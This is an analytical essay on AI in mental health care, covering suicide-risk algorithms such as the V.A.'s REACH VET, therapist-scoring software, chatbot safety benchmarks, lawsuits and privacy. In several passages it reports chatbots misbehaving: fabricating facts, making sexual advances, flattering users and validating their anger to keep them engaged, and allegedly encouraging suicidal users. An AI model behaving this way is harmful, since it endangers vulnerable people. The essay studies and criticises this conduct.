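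SAM's users were in a better position than this because their students were already in therapy. In the 2019 pilot, 29 of the 60 students reported some risk of suicide or self-harm. How much false alarms matter also depends on what happens to students after they are flagged. It might be reasonable to talk briefly with 147 students who turn out to be fine in order to find 17 who aren't, but not to send those 147 to a hospital.

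### REACH VET

Since 2017, the Veterans Health Administration has used a risk algorithm on a far larger scale, in a program called REACH VET. Each month, software takes 61 variables from the records of every patient the agency has treated in the past two years. They include obvious ones, such as a recent psychiatric hospitalization, and less obvious ones, such as arthritis, taking statins and living in the western United States. A formula weights and combines the variables to estimate each patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days.

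The program flags the top 0.1 per cent of patients at each facility, about 6,000 people nationally. A coordinator alerts their clinicians, who review the patients' care and contact them. Early on, in March 2017, staff tried to reach only 43 per cent of flagged patients, compared with 99 per cent in September 2021, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by the V.A.'s John McCarthy.

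McCarthy told Khullar that the V.A. had considered being vague about why it was calling, but decided to tell veterans plainly that it had identified them as at risk for suicide. One veteran confirmed that he'd had suicidal thoughts. He was also sick, lonely and broke, and a social worker discovered that he needed only one more form to receive thousands of dollars in benefits. The money let him move closer to his family. His case reflects well on the program, but veterans the algorithm doesn't flag may be missing the same form.

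Khullar reports that psychiatric admissions fell by eight per cent among high-risk patients and documented suicide attempts by five per cent. These figures seem to come from *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), and the first looks like a misreading. The researchers estimated 0.08 fewer admissions per person over six months, which is eight fewer per hundred patients, not an eight per cent fall. They describe the result for attempts as a 5 per cent reduction in probability, but it is an absolute difference of 0.05, or about five fewer people per hundred with a documented attempt.

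A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the program look much better than it was. Patients enter the top tier when they are at their worst, so most need less hospital care afterward, with or without the program. Admissions per flagged patient fell by 0.77 between the six months before the flag and the six months after. When the researchers applied the algorithm to records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, admissions per patient it would have flagged fell by 0.72.

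To allow for other changes in V.A. care, they also looked at patients just below the cutoff. With the program running, admissions fell by 0.22 more among flagged patients than among those who narrowly missed being flagged. In the earlier period, the gap was 0.16. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps, 0.06, or 0.08 after adjusting for age and sex.

The estimate for attempts is less reliable. It rose from 0.02 to 0.05 after the adjustment for age and sex, which is surprising because the groups were so similar in age and sex. The program probably reduced attempts, especially since staff may have recorded more attempts because they were paying closer attention to these patients. But V.A. employees evaluated their own program without a randomized trial, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

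### Why deaths did not fall

Khullar was right that nobody had shown that REACH VET reduces deaths by suicide. In the evaluation, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28 per cent) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25 per cent) before the program. The study was too small to establish whether the program affected suicide deaths. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would need about 430,000 observations to detect a 10 per cent reduction, and they had about 150,000.

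Later evidence gives little support to Khullar's suggestion that preventing deaths might take years of frequent contact. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for up to two years and found no association between the program and deaths. The two-year estimate was an 8 per cent lower risk of suicide, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32 per cent reduction to a 24 per cent increase. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy suggest that the program may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods.

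A simpler explanation is that the algorithm flags very few of the people who die. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the 61-variable model to records from five months of 2018. In an average month, it flagged 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days, compared with 179 among all V.A. patients. Even saving every flagged patient would have prevented only about 2 per cent of those 179 deaths.

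A flagged patient who survived may still have been at serious risk, so the flag wasn't necessarily a false alarm. Within the month, 5.2 per cent of flagged patients attempted or died by suicide, about 170 times the rate among everyone else. A risk of one in twenty is an excellent reason to phone someone. The V.A. could reach more of the people who die by lowering the cutoff, but clinicians would then have to call many more patients, whose average risk would be lower.

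### The revised model

In 2024 an investigation by The Fuller Project, published in The Markup as *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help*, found that the model gave priority to white men and ignored survivors of sexual violence. The V.A. had considered including military sexual trauma but decided against it. In June 2025 the agency introduced REACH VET 2.0, which counts military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

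Khullar mentioned that the V.A. was working on an upgrade with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In its summary *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the laboratory describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on the records of more than seven million veterans, that identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. Dent and colleagues' data on deaths end in 2021, so they can't show whether the new version saves lives.

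Jodie Trafton, who runs the V.A. center that evaluates mental-health programs, told Khullar that there might eventually be separate models for women, older adults and young men. A test on another group, veterans involved in the legal system, suggests modest gains. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, tailoring the model to them would add about five patients a month to the program, all because it predicted more suicide attempts, though no more deaths.

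No version of REACH VET can flag veterans who don't use V.A. care. Khullar's example is Joshua Omvig, a young soldier who resisted his family's pleas to seek professional help and died by suicide after returning from Iraq. The 2007 law on veteran suicide is named after him. Of the veterans who died by suicide in 2023, 61 per cent had received no V.A. health care in the year before, according to the Louisiana Department of Veterans Affairs' *LDVA Shares VA National Veteran Suicide Prevention Annual Report Findings*. The V.A.'s 2026 report shows the suicide rate falling among enrolled veterans and rising among other veterans, according to FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026). This difference isn't good evidence that REACH VET works, because enrolled veterans get many other services and the studies of the program itself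 found no effect on deaths.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, told Khullar about an algorithm he had studied. The algorithm, which was unconnected with the V.A., was meant to find patients with substantial health needs so that they could get extra support. Medical records have no variable for how sick someone is, so the designers used medical costs, which tend to be higher for sicker people. But health spending was much lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, so the algorithm dramatically underestimated how sick the Black patients were.

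An algorithm like this can predict costs perfectly and still direct help to the wrong people. Removing race from its inputs wouldn't solve the problem, because the bias comes from what the designers chose to predict. REACH VET avoids this mistake by predicting death by suicide directly. But it relies on recorded diagnoses and suicide attempts, so it may miss risk in patients whose problems were never recorded.

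Pestian's newest project may be more prone to the problem Obermeyer found. Khullar says it combines records from nine million pediatric visits with data on neighborhood pollution, weather, income, schooling and green space to estimate whether a child is likely to be diagnosed with anxiety soon. It uses diagnosis as a stand-in for anxiety, much as the algorithm Obermeyer studied used cost as a stand-in for sickness. An anxious child whose family can't get an appointment may never be diagnosed, and a model trained on diagnoses could learn to treat similar children as low risk.

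Pestian said the work had not yet been fully peer-reviewed. He was already thinking about how doctors would tell parents that a child who looked fine would become very anxious within two months. Some of those warnings would be false alarms, and being told to expect anxiety could make a child anxious. A forecast would be worth those risks only if it let doctors do something for the child that they wouldn't have done otherwise.

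### Scoring the therapist

The British company ieso uses A.I. to assess therapists as well as patients' progress. Under a contract with the National Health Service that began in 2013, its therapists provide C.B.T. by text chat, so every session leaves a transcript. Software scores each transcript on how well the therapist set an agenda, assigned homework and delivered C.B.T. techniques. Supervisors can use the scores to give feedback. A dashboard also tracks the symptoms that patients report from session to session.

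Mistakes do less harm here than in a school or a hospital, because a supervisor can read the transcript and disagree if the software wrongly gives a session a low score. Michelle Sherman, one of about six hundred ieso therapists, told Khullar that she found the dashboard daunting but indispensable because it showed her where she had made mistakes. But therapists may start working for the score. The software can easily detect whether a therapist set an agenda, but a therapist might help a patient more by abandoning the agenda when something important comes up.

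The patients' symptom scores can help check this, and ieso was studying how they relate to what therapists and patients say. By the time of Khullar's essay, the company had analyzed more than half a million sessions and hoped to use the findings to build a program that could deliver C.B.T. by itself. To do that, it would need to know which parts of the sessions made patients better and whether those parts still worked without a therapist, not just which sessions followed the C.B.T. manual.

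## Khullar's concerns: safety, privacy, misplaced trust and the human relationship

An automated therapist of the kind ieso hoped to build could see far more patients than the company's six hundred human therapists, and this scale worries Khullar. He writes that any flaws in such systems will be "multiplied by the millions who use them." An incompetent human therapist harms only their own patients. The writer Brian Christian told Khullar that in systems operating at enormous scale, "a single point of failure can have catastrophic consequences."

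### Fabrication, sexual advances and a declaration of love

Khullar's examples of failure all come from A.I. systems that weren't built for therapy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told him that large language models don't really understand what they are saying, so they can make things up. Galactica, a model from Meta, told a user that Elon Musk had died in a car crash in 2018. Some users of Replika, a companion app, reported aggressive sexual advances from the chatbot. A test version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the Times reporter Kevin Roose, "You're married, but you love me."

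In therapy, agreeing with something untrue is a more serious kind of fabrication than false news about Musk, because patients mostly talk about their own lives, which the chatbot can't check. One sample conversation in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) involves a user who believes that planes are stealing his thoughts. Across more than a thousand difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 27 per cent of replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards, compared with 92 per cent from the October version.

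An improvement that large in two months is the best reply to Christian. OpenAI used one update to change how ChatGPT answers everyone, and nobody could retrain a country's therapists that fast. But an update can also make the answers worse for everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days.

The Bing episode suggested that chatbots can become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that persisted. Roose had been chatting for about two hours, and Microsoft responded by capping the length of conversations. OpenAI later had to strengthen its own safeguards so that they would "remain reliable in long conversations", as it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most*. By October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations. People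 who use a chatbot as a therapist tend to have long conversations, so a safe first reply is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe for them.

### How chatbots answer a suicidal user

Khullar writes at length about software that detects suicidal people, but in the copy of his essay posted on the psychiatrist Ronnie Stangler's website, he doesn't discuss what a chatbot should say to them. This now looks like the largest gap in his treatment of safety.

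OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is rough because such conversations are so rare that false alarms can distort the count. But even a tenth of that number would make ChatGPT one of the places where people most often disclose suicidal thoughts.

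*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, tests how models reply in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' side of each conversation and settled on a weighted list of things a good reply should do. A model's score is the share of the total weight it earns, so a reply that does things worth 90 points out of 120 scores 75 per cent. The best of 25 models scored 88.4 per cent and the median model 71.4.

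The models were good at avoiding harm but worse at helping. The median model met 94.5 per cent of the criteria for harmlessness but only 46 per cent of those for calming the situation. In 35 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for connecting the user with help. The models usually still offered some route to human help in these cases. When the researchers examined 200 of them, they found no such route in only 5.5 per cent, or about 2 per cent of all the crises that the models recognized.

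Many of the omissions don't seem to come from inability. Rein and colleagues showed models two replies, their own, which had failed a criterion, and another that met it. When given the criterion, the models nearly always identified the reply that met it, but without it they usually chose their own. Their explanations sometimes defended leaving the step out, and some of those may have been right. The top-scoring model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words, which may be more than someone in crisis wants to read. Correcting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

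Khullar's own session with ChatGPT, which was short on questions, hinted at another weakness. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, tested 125 configurations of 33 models on conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. On clinical judgment, almost all scored near 100. On exploring the risk, which means asking the questions a clinician would ask, scores ran from 22 to 93. The best models now do this well, so the choice of chatbot matters a great deal. (Two of the authors list a health company, Kivira Health, as their affiliation.)

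It matters even more with companion apps. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues ran 960 simulated conversations between public chatbots and a language model playing users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. They measured how many conversations had at least five instances of harmful behavior, such as endorsing the user's hopelessness or encouraging a plan. The rate was 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 17 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 36 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 77 per cent for Replika and 82.5 per cent for Grok 4.3. The highest rate, 92.5 per cent, came from a Character.AI persona called "Therapist".

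A GPT model did the scoring, and human experts reviewed its definitions but not its scores, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the gap between the best and worst products is too wide to be explained by scoring errors. The result for "Therapist" is especially bad because a user looking for help would likely choose it. Companion apps also responded sympathetically fairly often but rarely referred anyone to crisis services, so a user can't judge a chatbot's safety by how warm it seems.

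### The lawsuits

Families of people who died have sued chatbot companies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer after her fourteen-year-old son died. A federal court in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before the court ruled on their merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

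Many of the suits against OpenAI are in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion behind that order discussed eight cases, five of them over deaths. The people who died were between 16 and 48 years old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it's a product, the families can win by showing that a defect caused the harm; otherwise, they would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

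One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and questions about faith. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. The suit alleges that when he asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone. Tech Justice Law (2026), the group representing the family, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental-health problems.

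These are one side's allegations, and no trial has tested them. If they are accurate, the case is unlike any Khullar considered, because Mathias wasn't looking for therapy. The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing doesn't apply to a boy who had a family, friends and no apparent need for treatment. A filter that screens for signs of crisis would also find little to stop in a discussion of Stoicism until very late.

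OpenAI denies responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old in the best-known case. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Those referrals are relevant, but so is what else ChatGPT told him, and the need to repeat them so often was good reason to think they weren't working.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they weren't. This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, since a misleading statement can break consumer law even if nobody can show what caused a particular death.

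### Regulators and Yara AI

On 6 November 2025, advisers to the F.D.A. met to discuss therapy devices based on generative A.I. The agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use A.I., but none that used generative A.I. to treat mental illness. The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, then riskier versions, including one for children. The meeting produced advice rather than rules. Woebot's app had closed four months earlier, partly because such guidance was lacking.

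Illinois had already passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through A.I., even if psychologists helped design it. The law also bars therapists from letting A.I. hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their mental states, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Read literally, it could rule out both kinds of software in Khullar's essay, the chatbots and an app like SAM. It does little about general-purpose chatbots that aren't sold as therapy, which people in distress often use. Illinois residents can still ask ChatGPT to play Freud, as Khullar did.

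California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. The first requirement is more useful, because people confide in chatbots even when they know they are machines, as Khullar did with Woebot and Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA when she asked him to leave the room.

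In November 2025, without waiting for regulators, the founder Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI, a therapy chatbot he had developed with a clinical psychologist. He had concluded that A.I. could help with everyday stress but was dangerous for people in crisis. However, someone seeking help with everyday stress can also be in crisis, sometimes in the same conversation.

The usual objection to closing such an app is that many of its users would get no help without it. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and reported in 2024 that thirty of them had volunteered that it stopped them from attempting suicide. The students had chosen to use the app and there was no comparison group, so the survey doesn't prove that Replika prevents suicide, but it would be callous to ignore what they said. Replika also did terribly in simulated crises, but an app can save some users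 and endanger others. Whether Braidwood's decision made people safer depends on where Yara's users went next. It probably did if they called a crisis line or a friend, but it may have made them less safe if they moved to a companion app.

### Who can read the conversation

Khullar predicts that companies will collect even more sensitive information about people, which "may get hacked or sold." Something close to both had already happened. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of therapy clinics, demanded ransoms from individual patients and published some of their therapists' notes. On 2 March 2023, three days after Khullar's essay appeared online, the Federal Trade Commission announced that the online therapy company BetterHelp would pay $7.8 million. The commission had accused it of promising to keep customers' email addresses and health information private,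 then giving them to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising.

Vastaamo and BetterHelp both used human therapists, so the privacy risk comes from keeping digital records, whether the therapist is a person or a chatbot. Chatbots add to that risk because they record everything a patient says, not just what a therapist would choose to write down.

The law also protects those records less. Since 1996, American federal courts have treated a patient's conversations with a licensed psychotherapist as privileged, which generally keeps them out of evidence. No equivalent privilege covers conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in July 2025 and said there should be one. The main federal law on medical privacy applies to health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover a chatbot that someone chooses to confide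 in.

Strangers may also be reading users' conversations with chatbots. Two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Even if that proves true, some human review may be hard to avoid, because a company can't easily learn how its chatbot responds to suicidal users if nobody reads the conversations.

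Khullar lists safety and privacy as separate worries, but protecting one can weaken the other. Someone might mention suicide in one chat and ask an innocent-sounding question in another, and a chatbot with no record of the first chat may give a dangerous answer in the second. OpenAI has responded with "safety summaries", which carry context from earlier conversations into later ones. These probably make ChatGPT safer, but they also require the company to keep notes on some users' crises.

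### Trust and attachment

After the reports of sexual advances, Replika's developers changed the software, and some users were heartbroken. "I just had a loving last conversation with my Replika," one wrote, "and I'm literally crying."

The user's mistake, if there was one, was to rely on the company behind Replika, which could change or remove the companion whenever it liked. A human therapist can also retire or move away, but has a professional duty to prepare patients for it. The user didn't necessarily overtrust Replika itself, which would mean relying on it more than its abilities justified, because people can love what they know to be a program without believing anything false about it.

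Khullar asks whether anyone should want teen-agers to take their troubles to an app rather than a friend. Liao and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that 72 per cent of American teen-agers had used A.I. companions. About a third of the teen-agers said they had chosen to discuss something serious with one instead of a person.

It is less clear whether this harms them. In a 2025 experiment by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at M.I.T. and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. A separate group led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard found that talking to an A.I. companion relieved loneliness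 about as well as talking to a person. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot could relieve loneliness in the short term and also make it easier to avoid going out later.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as for suicidal planning. On its test of conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 50 to 97 per cent between August and October 2025. The company now trains its models to encourage users to spend time with other people. This is a sensible policy, though it may reduce usage. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of building in flattery and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged.

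### What a person adds

Khullar's last concern, that a chatbot has no experiences of its own to draw on, would remain even if the chatbot were safe, private and good for its users' friendships. Nicole Smith-Perez, a therapist in Virginia, told him that she often connects with clients who are women of color by drawing on her own experience as a Black woman. A.I. can try to fake this, she said, but it "doesn't live, and it doesn't have experiences."

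She is surely right that a chatbot which claimed to have lived through racism would be lying. But many patients can't find a therapist who shares their background, so her clients are getting something the present system doesn't offer most people. Smith-Perez also acknowledged to Khullar that people intimidated by therapy may find a bot easier to approach. A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues supports her. People interviewed by a virtual human were less afraid to disclose things about themselves when they believed a computer was running it than when they believed a person was.

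Khullar's example is a doctor he knows who sneaked a beer to a terminally ill patient, to give him something to savor. The idea, he writes, "didn't appear in any clinical playbook." The gesture is moving partly because the doctor broke a rule and took responsibility for it. Few people would want a chatbot to break its clinical rules as a kindness to a patient. The beer is also an example of medicine at its best, and a chatbot should be compared with the care that patients usually get, which may be a rushed appointment or none.

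Earlier in the essay, Khullar doubts that every treatment requires a bond. Woebot's researchers argued that users do bond with the app. In 2021 Darcy and her colleagues published a study of 36,070 users who answered a standard questionnaire on therapeutic alliance, the bond and shared purpose between patient and therapist. Within five days of starting, users rated their bond with Woebot an average of 3.8 out of 5. Earlier studies found 4.0 for individual C.B.T. with a human therapist and 3.8 for group C.B.T.

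The company was studying its own product, the comparison groups came from other studies with different patients, and people who disliked Woebot had probably stopped using it before they could answer the questionnaire. The questionnaire is also a strange fit for an app, because it measures the bond through statements such as that the therapist likes the patient, or cares about the patient even when the patient does things the therapist disapproves of. No one at the other end of Woebot liked or cared about the users, so a high score, taken literally, shows that they believed something false. The best evidence for a bond with Woebot is then also evidence for Khullar's worry about misplaced trust. Users may have meant only that the app felt friendly, in which case the score doesn't measure what it measures with a human therapist.

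The essay's closing scene brings these concerns together. Standing among the cabinets of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, Khullar remembers the message Woebot sent him after his patient's collapse, and imagines an app that would have deserved the credit he was tempted to give Woebot. It would have detected the hospital's alert, the rise in his pulse recorded by his watch and his restless night, and asked in the morning whether he needed help. He might have put his feelings into words, he writes, while sharing them with no one, "unless you count the machines." To do this, the app would have to read a patient's medical information and monitor Khullar's body while he slept.

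### Khullar's later essays

Khullar's later writing on A.I. has been more about diagnosis than therapy. In *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?*, which The New Yorker published in September 2025, he describes a Harvard system called CaBot that worked through a difficult case and reached the same diagnosis as an expert physician. He is more positive about A.I.'s abilities there than he was in 2023, when his examples of language models were mostly bland or alarming. He still worries about people trusting A.I. too much, and that worry now extends to doctors, who may lose their skills if they rely on software to reason for them.

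His view of the human relationship has changed less. In "The Role of Doctors Is Changing Forever", from December 2025, he argues that doctors should stop seeing themselves as the high priests of health care and go back to being healers. In the 2023 essay, he quoted a similar warning he wrote down on his first day of medical school, that as doctors gain clinical skills, it gets easier to dismiss the compassion and curiosity they arrived with.
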